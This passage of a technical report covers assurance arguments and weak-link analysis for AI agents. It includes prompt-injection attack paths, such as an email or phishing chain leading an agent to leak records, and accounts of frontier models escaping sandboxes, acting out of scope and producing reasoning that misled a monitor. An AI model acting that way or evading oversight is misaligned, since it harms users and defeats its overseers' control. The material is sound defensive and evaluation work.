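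The third step is doubtful. A girder has a margin for error that a small mistake in one measurement will rarely use up, so the engineer can trust the girder even though at least one measurement is probably wrong. The retailer has no such margin, because one open network route is enough to violate the records property.

Pollock also discusses a fair lottery in which exactly one of a million tickets will win. The claim that any given ticket will lose is 99.9999% likely to be true. Taking the minimum across all the tickets gives the same 99.9999% for the claim that every ticket will lose, yet that claim is certainly false. Pollock answers that the principle applies only when no other argument counts against the conclusion, and here the rules of the lottery provide one. Safety engineers seldom have such a clear counterargument, though they may suspect that a long list of likely claims contains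 an error without knowing where it is.

### A cap on graded evidence

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, apply a minimum to the evidence from test environments, which they call sandboxes even when these are simulators or supervised trials. They grade the evidence on fifteen dimensions, such as timing, containment and the realism of attacks. The grades are Absent, Weak, Moderate and Strong, and unclear evidence counts as Absent. For a deployment claim D, reviewers list the relevant dimensions, Rel(D), meaning those whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument. If e(d) is the grade on dimension d, the highest grade the claim can receive is

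L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D).

One of their examples is a hypothetical test of an AI agent on two existing benchmarks, WebArena, which provides copies of websites, and ToolSandbox, which provides simulated tools. The agent completes most of its tasks, and its developer claims that it can safely operate real accounts. The rule works as follows:

1. The test keeps complete, repeatable records, so the evidence is Strong on observability and reproducibility.
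2. It leaves out hidden malicious instructions and actions that nobody can undo. The evidence is therefore Weak on attacks and on whether the consequences resemble those in real use.
3. It provides no evidence that permission checks would contain an agent with access to real accounts, so containment is Absent.
4. The minimum is Absent, and the test does not support the claim at all.

Running more tasks would not change this result. Moderate evidence of containment would raise the cap only to Weak, and the cap would not rise again until both of the Weak dimensions improved. The developer can still make the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the tools it had in the test.

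The result depends on which dimensions are listed as relevant. Leaving containment off the list raises the cap, while exaggerating the evidence on a dimension already rated Strong has no effect. Singh and colleagues therefore want reviewers to derive the list from the hazards and threats, and to justify it. A separate safeguard can legitimately shorten the list. For example, if an interlock keeps a robot within safe limits whatever its model does, the model's perception may no longer be relevant. It is still relevant if the interlock relies on the same sensors as the model.

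### The product rule and the Fréchet bounds

With probabilities, the engineers can calculate more than a cap. The chance that claims A and B are both true is P(A) × P(B given A). If the claims are independent, this is the product of their separate probabilities. If nobody knows how the claims depend on each other, the Fréchet bounds still limit the answer:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

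The upper bound holds because the probability that all the claims are true cannot exceed that of the least likely claim. The lower bound comes from adding up the engineers' doubts, which are 1%, 1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. The chance that at least one claim is false is therefore at most 18%, so the chance that all are true is at least 82%.

| Necessary claims | Minimum | Product | Guaranteed lower bound |
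|---|---|---|---|
| Five, at 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Twenty at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| A hundred at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0 |

Treated as a probability, the minimum is the highest value consistent with the figures for the parts. It is correct only if the weakest claim is false whenever any other claim is false. For the retailer, this would mean that the network rules and staff practices never go wrong unless an intruder already controls the server. The lower bound is correct if no two claims are ever false together. In the lottery, two tickets cannot both win, so the bound correctly gives a zero chance that every ticket loses, while the product gives 37%.

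If one mistake can make several necessary claims false together, the argument has fewer separate ways to fail, so the probability that all the claims are true is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. Shared causes have the opposite effect on backups, where they make overall failure more likely.

The minimum also does not depend on the number of claims. It is far higher for the argument with twenty claims than for the one with five, although their products are almost equal.

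Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that multiplying the confidence figures for the parts gives exactly the right figure for the whole when each is conditional on the earlier parts holding. Their example, from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, is the claim that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company must detect a new kind of attack, revise its safety case and switch the system off. The confidence in each stage, given that the earlier ones succeed, is 48%, 81% and 56%. The product is 22%, less than half the figure for the weakest stage.

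Singh and colleagues grade claims on an ordered scale without numerical values, so the grades can't be multiplied like probabilities. The lowest grade is still a sound cap on the whole argument, because an argument can't be better supported than a claim it needs. Suppose Strong meant at least 99% confidence. One necessary claim below 99% would keep the whole argument below 99%, but twenty necessary claims graded Strong could leave it as low as 80%. The lowest grade can therefore justify refusing a deployment but not approving one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, warning that Strong grades on every dimension do not prove the evidence sufficient. The cap also requires consistent grading. If reviewers are harsher about containment than about timing, the lowest grade may not identify the weakest evidence.

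### Averages that hide a weak claim

Many published methods use more complicated formulas. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods for NASA and found that nine could give implausible results. They could not fairly test the other three because they had no suitable worked example.

A method by Ayoub and colleagues rates how well the evidence supports each claim, then averages the ratings of claims about different hazards. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards:

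1. A formal proof shows that the design eliminates each of the first 20 hazards, and each proof earns a rating of 0.80. Tests and a fault tree earn 0.815 for the last hazard.
2. The average is (20 × 0.80 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801, and the argument passes.
3. Suppose someone entered the wrong premises into the program that checked one of the proofs. That proof no longer shows anything useful about its hazard, and its rating falls to 0.05.
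4. The average falls only to (19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765. The argument still passes, because the method's measure of remaining uncertainty is low, at 0.096.

One hazard has not been shown to be under control, yet the overall rating hardly changes. The minimum rating would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.05. The product would have been less informative, because it was already below 0.01 with all the proofs intact. If the ratings were probabilities, the original argument would also deserve little trust, unless the doubts about different hazards largely overlapped.

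Another method's result barely depended on whether the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%.

They object that nobody has shown that these methods give trustworthy answers in practice, though they do not dispute the underlying probability theory. The only empirical evidence they found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 experts. They also found no reliable source for the input figures, such as how strongly a given kind of test supports a given claim, and they warn that people can place undeserved trust in precise numbers.

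Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the calculation for the 21 hazards should never have started. In their approach, reviewers first judge whether the argument is logically sound, and only then attach numbers. A claim with a rating of 0.05 would fail this review. The reviewers then choose a formula that suits how the subclaims are related. The table shows the results of applying several of Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas to the same three figures.

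| Relation between the subclaims | Formula | Result for 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All necessary and independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Separate, equally important parts of the problem | Average | 0.85 |
| Alternative support for one claim, fully overlapping | Maximum | 0.90 |
| Alternative support for one claim, independent | 1 minus the product of doubts | 0.997 |

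They used to recommend the sum of doubts and the product for every argument, but now find the results too low for general use. Their new formula takes a weighted average, which does not give the chance that all the claims are true. In one example, three groups of hazards carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, with confidence of 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%, but the chance that all three claims are true is at most 80%. The average measures how much of the total concern the evidence has removed. It would be the right probability if exactly one of three situations were going to arise, as when a robot will work in one of three buildings and nobody yet knows which.

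The retailer's records could leak by any route at any time, so they are safe only if all five claims are true. The average confidence in the claims is 96%, but the chance that they are all true is at most 90%.

The soundness review catches a worthless claim, but it may not catch one that reviewers accept too readily. If they accept twenty claims with 99% confidence and one with 70%, the average confidence is still 97.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest also checking the product of the confidences and the sum of the doubts, since both change sharply when one claim is weaker.

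### Separating doubt from missing evidence

A confidence of 50% could mean that the evidence is evenly divided or that there is no evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, distinguish the two by giving each claim three figures that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r results in favour of a claim and s against it, and their usual starting weight of 2, the figures are

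- belief: r / (r + s + 2);
- disbelief: s / (r + s + 2);
- uncertainty: 2 / (r + s + 2).

The retailer's 50 failed test connections would give the network claim a belief of 0.96 and an uncertainty of 0.04. The 500 replies that the filter stopped would give a belief of 0.996. These figures assume that the tests resemble real conditions.

Herd and colleagues give each inference separate figures for confidence in the conclusion if the premise is true and if it is false. They treat assumptions similarly. The analyst can leave a result conditional on an assumption or combine it with the confidence in that assumption, taking care to do so only once.

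In one worked example, two necessary subclaims have beliefs of 0.82 and 0.85. A form of multiplication, followed by a discount for the final inference, gives the top claim a belief of 0.74. Perfect evidence would raise this only to 0.86, because every inference between the evidence and the top claim adds some uncertainty.

Unlike a plain average, the method makes doubts about inferences visible, but it does not supply the reliable inputs or practical trials that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Herd and colleagues set the belief for every inference in their example to 0.95 by hand, and a large argument would need many such figures. Their multiplication also assumes that the evidence for different claims comes from independent sources, which they acknowledge is often untrue, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model.

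### A second line of argument

Engineers call an argument multi-legged when two or more lines of reasoning support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the doubts are independent, they multiply to 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the doubts overlap completely, static analysis adds nothing and the confidence stays at 95%.

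Suppose two people report that a president has been assassinated. Their agreement is good evidence if people in their community report events independently, but it would count against the story if people there confirmed each other's statements only when they had invented them. Pollock would use the stronger argument alone in either case. He concludes that two arguments do not automatically strengthen each other, and that a reasoner needs to know how reliable joint reports are.

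If degrees of confidence are treated as probabilities, Pollock's minimum rule can overstate confidence in a set of necessary claims, because the claims can't be more likely to all be true than the least likely of them is. His maximum rule can understate confidence in a conclusion supported by alternative arguments, because the conclusion is at least as likely as the strongest argument makes it, provided that neither argument makes the other less credible.

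A shared assumption can cancel most of the gain from a second argument. The retailer's reply claim rests on the access claim or the filter claim. Suppose these support it with 95% and 90% confidence. Treating them as independent gives 99.5%, close to the 99% that the engineers started with. But if the database check and the filter both rely on the harness to identify the sender, a forged sender address could defeat both. If the engineers are 96% sure that the harness identifies senders correctly, the calculation becomes:

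1. When the identification is correct, the access argument has a remaining doubt of 1 − 0.95/0.96, or 1.0%, and the filter argument has one of 1 − 0.90/0.96, or 6.3%.
2. If these remaining doubts are independent, both arguments fail together only 0.07% of the time.
3. When the identification is wrong, neither argument supports the claim.
4. Overall confidence is 0.96 × 0.9993 = 95.9%, less than one percentage point better than the access argument alone.

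More filters that rely on the same identification of the customer could never raise confidence in the reply claim above 96%, but a filter that identified the customer in another way could. Lowering confidence in the reply claim from 99% to 95.9% reduces the product for the retailer's five claims from 83% to 80%.

Bloomfield and Rushby account for doubt about independence by multiplying the combined confidence by their confidence that the arguments are independent. If they are 90% confident that testing and static analysis are sufficiently independent, they reduce the combined figure from 99.5% to 89.5%. This reduction is too large, because the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Even if the two overlapped completely, the engineers would still have the result from testing, so the figure should be at least 0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95%, or 99.05%. Multiplying is appropriate when a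 doubt would undermine both arguments, such as doubt about whether the engineers tested and analysed the version now in use.

For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram with probabilities for how claims affect each other. In one example with invented figures, a wrong specification can mislead both the programmers and the people who decide which test results are correct, and incorrect software passes its tests 33% of the time. Requiring good evidence that the specification is testable lowers this to 13%. Someone has to identify such connections by hand, because an ordinary assurance argument does not record them.

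### Choosing a rule for a decision

Suppose the retailer will launch the agent only with at least 95% confidence in the records property. At the original figures, the minimum, 90% for the software claim, is enough for the retailer to refuse the launch, because nothing the engineers learn about the other claims could raise confidence in the argument above 90%.

If the engineers then raise the software claim to 96%, the minimum becomes 95%, but it cannot justify the launch because the doubts still add up to 12%. That guarantees only 88% confidence in the whole, and multiplying the confidences also gives 88%. To be sure of 95% without knowing how the claims depend on each other, the engineers must keep the total doubt to five percentage points. That allows an average of one point per claim for five claims, or a quarter of a point for twenty. If the product meets the target but the guaranteed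 bound does not, the decision depends on the claims being independent, and the case should include evidence that they are.

The minimum can also badly understate risk. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest averaging the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong, weighted by confidence in the argument. Suppose no record leaks if every claim is true, and there is a 20% chance of a leak if any claim is false. For the original five claims, the chance of a leak is 3.4% using the product and 2.0% using the minimum. For twenty claims, each with 99% confidence, it is 3.6% using the product and 0.2% using the minimum.

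By either the product or the minimum, the software claim is the one for the retailer to improve next. Raising it from 90% to 95% increases the product from 83% to 88%, whereas making the reply, network and custody claims certain would increase it only to about 86%. When twenty claims are held with equal confidence, the minimum doesn't show which to improve, and the engineers may do better to simplify the system so that its safety depends on fewer claims.

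All these calculations depend on the input figures. If the engineers cannot tell whether the software claim warrants 80% or 95% confidence, the product could be from 74% to 88%. This range is much wider than the gap between the product and the guaranteed bound, so better evidence about the software would help more than a more refined formula.

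## Methods for finding weakest links across a system

A formula for combining confidence can account only for claims that someone has listed, so the retailer's engineers need to search the whole system for weak links. They can list what the system contains and what its safety case assumes, work out how the parts could fail, trace the routes open to an attacker, and then test the live system.

### Components and assumptions

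The first list gives every component's version, owner and connections. The entry for the mail connector might record that it is version 2.3, was written by an outside supplier, is updated by the infrastructure team, accepts mail from anyone, passes text to the harness, and runs on the same server as the output filter. Staff can use the version to look up published flaws, and the owner must install the fix. The shared server is a possible common cause of failure for the connector and the filter.

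Software can produce much of this list. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the packages in a program, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. Neither necessarily records which agent can use which tool. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that recovers such connections from an agent's source code, and compares it with three existing inventory tools on 100 public projects. The longest inventory had 3,615 entries but no agents or connections. AgentFlow's inventory had 2,295 entries and 1,008 connections, such as those between an agent and its tools or memory.

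An inventory made from source code leaves out anything the code does not reference, such as a forgotten second mail server, and it cannot show what a live database key permits. AgentFlow also covers only Python programs built with five common toolkits.

The second list is a register of assumptions, each with a test that would show it to be false.

| Assumption | Test that would show it false |
|---|---|
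| The harness holds any refund that takes an order above 50 pounds | Request 51 pounds on a dummy order |
| The database key opens only the sender's orders | Use the key to request another customer's order |
| The output filter blocks replies instead of only logging them | Send an invented customer's record through the live filter to an internal address |
| The approver reads each request | Occasionally submit a request with an obviously false reason |
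| A purchase keeps one order number | Look for card payments linked to two order numbers |

Singh and colleagues offer six headings for checking that such a register is complete: fidelity, coverage, observability, containment, transfer and governance. Under "transfer", for example, the engineers would ask whether results from a test copy carry over to the live system. Some assumptions have no decisive test, such as the claim that the mail connector contains no undiscovered flaw. The register can also include only assumptions that somebody has noticed.

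### Failure modes and unsafe actions

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) takes the components one at a time and asks how each could fail, why, and with what result. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists it among the basic tools of safety engineering. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts it to AI by linking failures in data, models, tools and organisations to their causes, to signals that staff could observe, and to controls. A row for the retailer's payment connector, set out vertically, might be:

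| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The connector pays a refund but returns no confirmation |
| Cause | The connection times out |
| Effect | The harness, which counts only confirmed payments, tries again, and a 40-pound refund becomes 80 pounds without approval |
| Signal | Two identical payments on one order within minutes |
| Control | A unique number on each request, which the payment service accepts only once |

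Each row of an FMEA supposes that one component has failed, so the method is well suited to finding single points of failure but poor at finding combinations of failures or tracing a fault through the rest of the system. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 widely used agent projects and found that failures rarely stayed within one component.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from Leveson's view of safety as a control problem. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

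1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or states of the system, that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of the controllers, which may be people or programs, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives.
3. For each command, they ask whether it could be unsafe to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
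4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about.

Here is the third stage for the harness's command to pay a refund:

- Omitted: the harness never pays a refund that the approver allowed. The customer loses out, but the refund property holds.
- Given when unsafe: the harness pays 40 pounds to a customer who has already received 40 pounds on the other half of a split purchase.
- Wrong time: the harness pays before the approver has answered.
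- Wrong duration: the harness leaves an approval open after the payment, and a later request uses it.

In the fourth stage, analysts can trace the split purchase to missing feedback, because the warehouse software sends the harness no message when two order numbers belong to one purchase. Analysts using FMEA could easily overlook this because no component has failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that STPA can identify losses that occur while every component in the control loop operates properly. The analysts would still have to include the warehouse in their diagram.

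There is little evidence of how much STPA finds. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects in an existing service. They judged that doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for the effort, but they made the judgement in hindsight, and it does not account for the defects they missed.

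STPA can also produce rules for software to enforce. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In the paper's example, which involves no attacker, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for the user's medical appointment and mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague. The paper starts with the loss of privacy, derives the requirement that emails must not include private reasons, and then turns this into an exact rule that event details must be kept from anyone not attending unless the user confirms otherwise. A program outside the agent would check each tool call against the rule.

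Doshi and colleagues modelled the agent in Alloy, a tool that checks every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, and the rules still let the agent move a meeting and notify the participants. The result does not cover longer sequences and depends on correct privacy labels for the data. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

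### Paths from an untrusted input

An attack graph shows how an attacker could move step by step from an untrusted input to a protected asset. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* describes a system that derives such graphs from facts and rules, and the 2026 paper labels each step as one or the other so that a reviewer can check it. Suppose the retailer's agent still has the support manager's credentials:

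1. Fact: anyone can email the agent.
2. Rule: someone who writes text that the model reads may be able to choose the model's next action.
3. Fact: the database key opens all 500,000 orders.
4. Fact: the mail credentials allow messages to any address.
5. Conclusion: a stranger may be able to obtain other customers' orders by email.

The three facts remain true until somebody changes the system. The attack then succeeds only if the model obeys the stranger and the output filter misses the records, so these two events form a minimal cut set. If the system had no filter, the model would be a single point of failure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also marks the points on such a graph where a defence could block the path. Here, credentials issued for a single email would remove the third and fourth steps.

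Automated permission analysis uses a similar search to calculate an agent's reach, then compares this with what the task needs. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) assigns each goal v a set of authorised tools, Λ(v), and a condition, Π(v), that limits how the agent may use them. For the goal "answer a delivery question", Λ(v) would contain reading an order and sending a reply, and Π(v) would require that the order belong to the sender. Reading someone else's order would therefore use an authorised tool but break the condition. The agent's excess tools are those that its credentials allow but that are not in Λ(v).

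This method depends on the user's stated objective being trustworthy. The retailer cannot assume that, because the person who wrote the email may be the attacker. It would have to define the permitted goals itself and keep the email from changing them.

Wang and colleagues searched 5,399 public agent programs for paths from prompts to powerful tools and found at least one in 238 of them. They checked a sample of 100 reports by hand and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path existed but led to a fairly harmless tool, such as a restricted calculator. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but that the search had not flagged, and found nine missed risks, mostly in programs with custom code.

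Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, searched 13,598 skills that a public marketplace had labelled clean. Their program connects two skills only if four conditions hold:

- the first skill's output is a type of data that the second can use;
- the agent can see that output;
- the agent can supply the second skill's input;
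- the skills' own files contain evidence for these connections.

The search found 612 dangerous chains. Li and colleagues planted malicious content for the first skill in each chain to read, and allowed up to two attempts. The attack succeeded on 79.2% of the chains, averaged over nine combinations of model and agent software. In 84 chains, a separate scanner had rated every skill safe. One chain combined a skill that reads email with one that sends it, and a phishing message led the agent to forward confidential contract figures. When the researchers uninstalled the sending skill, the agent refused the same request.

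### Tests of the running system

The analyses so far apply to the system that the engineers believe they have. A configuration check compares that system with the live one. Every hour, a program could read the retailer's refund limit, filter mode, network rules and key permissions, and report any difference from an approved baseline. The check would miss errors in the baseline itself, such as a refund limit of 500 pounds that someone approved by mistake.

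A direct test works even if the baseline is wrong. To test the closed network, the engineers try to reach an outside address from the agent's own server. They should also confirm that the same test program can reach the payment service, because a broken program would also fail to reach the outside address. The DNS misconfiguration at OpenAI showed that testing one kind of connection is not enough. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, a set of tests that check an evaluation harness for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access.

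AI models can do some of the work of finding weak links. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) found that frontier models reliably exploit common misconfigurations that researchers planted in a sandbox. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was investing in automation that uses its models to continuously test the boundaries of its research environments.

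Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how the rest of the system responds. In a copy of the system, the retailer's engineers could cut the connection just after the payment service pays a 40-pound refund. If a second payment goes out, the control in the FMEA row does not work. They could also stop the output filter and check that the system holds replies instead of sending them unfiltered. Each test covers only the fault the engineers chose to inject.

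In adversarial testing, people or programs attack the product as a real attacker would. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) includes attacks on an agent's tools, skills, memory, message channels, configuration and logs, most of which a test of the model alone would leave out. In SC Magazine UK's *Why Testing AI Models in Isolation Misses the Real Security Risk*, Peter Garraghan describes an assistant at a large software company that avoided forbidden topics and did not readily leak data. His team noticed that its answers were structured like database records, hid database commands in ordinary requests, and obtained company information that users should not have been able to see. The causes were weak access controls and missing input filters. Garraghan runs a company that sells such tests, but his example still supports testing the whole product, because a benchmark of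 the model alone has no company database to expose.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested a whole product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and found two new security flaws. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement on brainai-pro.pages.dev, the demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. A tester who tried such an attack once would miss the flaw about half the time, while one who made five independent attempts would miss it about 3% of the time.

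### Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators

After the incidents at Irregular, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Published in August 2026, they combine several of the methods above:

- Verified configuration: besides checking before every evaluation that the network is closed, the evaluator keeps the keys for the one permitted connection, to the model, outside the sandbox.
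- Supervised probing: the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the internet stays off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.
- Solvable tasks: the evaluator confirms that each challenge has a solution, so that the model has less reason to stray.
- Explicit scope: every prompt sets out the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits as instructions.
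- Live monitoring: a monitor that has the scope of the exercise follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

When an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

Verifying the configuration addresses the direct cause of the incidents, and some evidence suggests that this matters more than a stronger sandbox. A search of Anthropic's internal evaluations found misconfigurations but no case of a model breaking through the sandbox itself, although OpenAI's models had done so in July. Anthropic has not published how many faults its partners' checks have found or missed.

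The prompts at Irregular had no written scope, but a written scope is weak protection by itself. In simulation, Mythos 5 usually took severely harmful actions even though it had one.

The most direct evidence is for monitoring. Anthropic tested its new live monitors on the incidents. It says they reliably catch the behaviour, but gives no detection rate. It also tested an existing monitor from its coding product. That monitor checks each action before it takes effect, and would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's.

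Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the transcript monitor, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% once researchers removed it. Hiding the reasoning would not always help, because the same monitor caught the research model only after that model had written about the harm it caused. An evaluator would do better to run two monitors, one with access to the reasoning and one without.

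Anthropic built the live monitors after the incidents, so catching those incidents is weak evidence that the monitors would catch new ones. Monitoring also depends on human review, and Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the problems its monitors flagged in its training environments. More independent evidence may come from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October six METR employees received access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without approval, apart from limited redactions.

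### What a clean result is worth

When a search finds nothing, the remaining risk depends on the search's detection rate, the share of existing faults it would find. Researchers more often publish the share of reported faults that are real.

The detection rate in Wang and colleagues' audit depends on how many agents with powerful tools went unreported. If there were as many of these as there were reports, then at the rates in their samples, the search would have found 73 real risks for every nine it missed, a detection rate of 89%. With ten times as many unreported agents, it would have missed 90 for every 73 it found, a rate of 45%.

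Li and colleagues say their detection rate can't be quantified because nobody knows how many exploitable chains exist, but their own comparison suggests that it is low. Their search reported 13 chains among 1,062 popular skills, and the attack worked on each chain in at least one agent. A cruder method, which matched skills by risk labels, listed 829,462 connections, and attacks on a random sample of 500 succeeded in 16.5% of tests. If those successes were as serious as the others, the stricter search missed more than 100,000 exploitable connections. The stricter search is a good way to find convincing examples, but finding no chains with it would be weak evidence that none exist.

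A better check is whether a search finds faults that are already known. Anthropic's wider transcript search found all four incidents the company already knew about. But four cases are too few to establish a high detection rate, because a search that finds only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The company's first search had missed one of the four because it left out the relevant transcripts, so a detection rate also has to reflect how much of the system the search covers.

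The retailer can measure its detection rate by planting faults. Suppose the engineers believe there is a 20% chance that the live system contains an unknown path from an incoming email to another customer's record. A colleague plants 20 such paths in a copy of the system. The engineers, who don't know where the paths are, find 15. They then search the live system in the same way and find nothing.

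1. The estimated detection rate is 15/20, or 75%.
2. The chance that a path exists and the search missed it is 20% × 25% = 5%.
3. The chance that no path exists is 80%.
4. Given the clean result, the chance that a path exists is 5 / (5 + 80) = 5.9%.

| Detection rate | Chance that a path remains after a clean search |
|---|---|
| Unknown | Anything up to 20% |
| 54% | 10% |
| 75% | 5.9% |
| 96% | 1.0% |

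The second row matters because 20 planted faults give only a rough estimate. Finding 15 of them shows, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the detection rate is at least 54%. The retailer would need a rate of about 96% to bring the remaining chance down to 1%, and the engineers would have to find all 74 of 74 planted faults to demonstrate that rate.

A second method helps if it misses different faults from the first. Two independent searches that each find 75% of faults would leave a 1.5% chance of a path, but if both always missed the same faults, the chance would stay at 5.9%. The measured rate applies only to faults that resemble the planted ones, and a colleague who has never heard of split orders will not plant one.

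## Limiting the damage when one component fails

A search that finds three-quarters of a system's faults leaves a quarter in place, so the retailer also needs a design that limits the harm from an undiscovered weak link. The engineers can add a safeguard that must also fail before harm occurs, which enlarges a minimal cut set. They can also reduce what a failed component can reach.

### Measures that require a second failure

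The table applies five common measures to the retailer's agent.

| Measure | Failure that was enough before | What must now fail as well |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound traffic blocked by default | The model obeys an email telling it to upload records to an outside site | Someone has left a route open, or a permitted connection has a flaw |
| Separated networks | An attacker takes over the mail connector, which shares a server with the output filter | A second flaw lets the attacker cross to the network that holds the filter and the orders |
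| Credentials limited to one task and a few minutes | A thief copies the agent's database key | The thief also gets into the service that issues keys |
| Approval for irreversible actions | The agent decides to delete the order table | The approver accepts the request without reading it |
| Automatic shutdown to a safe state | The agent starts refunding every order | The monitor misses it, or the stop order has no effect |

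Each measure helps only to the extent that a second failure is unlikely. Approval is the weakest of the five if staff accept nearly everything. The retailer could do better by making deletions reversible for two days, as Railway did after the PocketOS incident.

The measures also slow research and require more computing power. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network limits, reduced permanent privileges and removed shared services that might contain flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this work significantly delayed research, and that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

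Shutdown requires a state in which it is safe to stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, points out that stopping at once can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. The retailer's agent can stop more easily, since staff can answer the emails. But stopping it safely still requires a check for unfinished payments, so it does not pay a refund twice after a restart.

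### Guards and runtime assurance

The use of guards, simple components that restrict complex ones, is part of a practice that engineers call runtime assurance. It usually works like this:

1. The complex component proposes an action.
2. A simple monitor checks whether the action would keep the system within limits that the engineers set in advance.
3. If it would, the action goes ahead. If not, the monitor blocks it or hands control to a simple backup, which brings the system to a safe state.

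The safety argument then needs strong evidence about the monitor and the backup, but much less about the complex component. For example, a few lines of code can stop total refunds on one card payment from exceeding 50 pounds without a recorded approval. Engineers can test every branch of that code, but they can't test the model on every email it might read.

A guard works only if every action passes through it and the model cannot alter the information it checks. It can enforce only rules that its designers can state exactly. For example, it can block a refund of 60 pounds for exceeding a set limit, but it can't determine whether a customer who asks for 40 pounds deserves a refund.

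Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, built such a design for agents that use tools. They treat the runtime, the software in which the model plans, as if an attacker already controlled it. Four trusted components surround it:

1. A gateway handles sensitive reads. It puts the raw data in a trusted store and gives the runtime only a reference number and a short summary.
2. The runtime plans with these and proposes an action, such as sending document 42 to an approver.
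3. The gateway writes out the full request in a fixed form, including the recipient and the document's version, and computes a fingerprint of it with a secret key. A policy engine approves or refuses exactly that request.
4. The executor, the only component that can perform outside actions, recomputes the fingerprint and checks that the approval is recent and unused. It then fetches the document and sends it.

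If the runtime changes the recipient after approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the executor refuses.

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw with GPT-4o-mini on three sets of attacks. In the first set, of 2,000 attacks, 91.65% succeeded against an undefended agent and none succeeded against SecureClaw. SecureClaw reduced the success rate from 31.48% to 0.64% in the second set, and from 93.95% to 3.23% in the third, which measures leaks. Another defence, Faramesh, also stopped every attack in the first set but did not reduce leaks at all, which supports their view that controlling actions and hiding data are separate tasks. SecureClaw also lowered the share of harmless tasks the agent completed in the second set, from 70.1% to 60.8%.

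They also set out which guarantee each component supports, by asking what an attacker who controlled it could do.

| Component taken over | What is lost |
|---|---|
| Runtime | Neither guarantee, except for what the summaries release and the policy allows |
| Gateway | Secrecy of the protected data; an approval may also no longer mean what it appears to |
| Data store | Secrecy of the protected data, and possibly the link between a reference number and the right document |
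| Policy engine | Control over actions, if it approves forbidden ones, and secrecy of the requests it reads |
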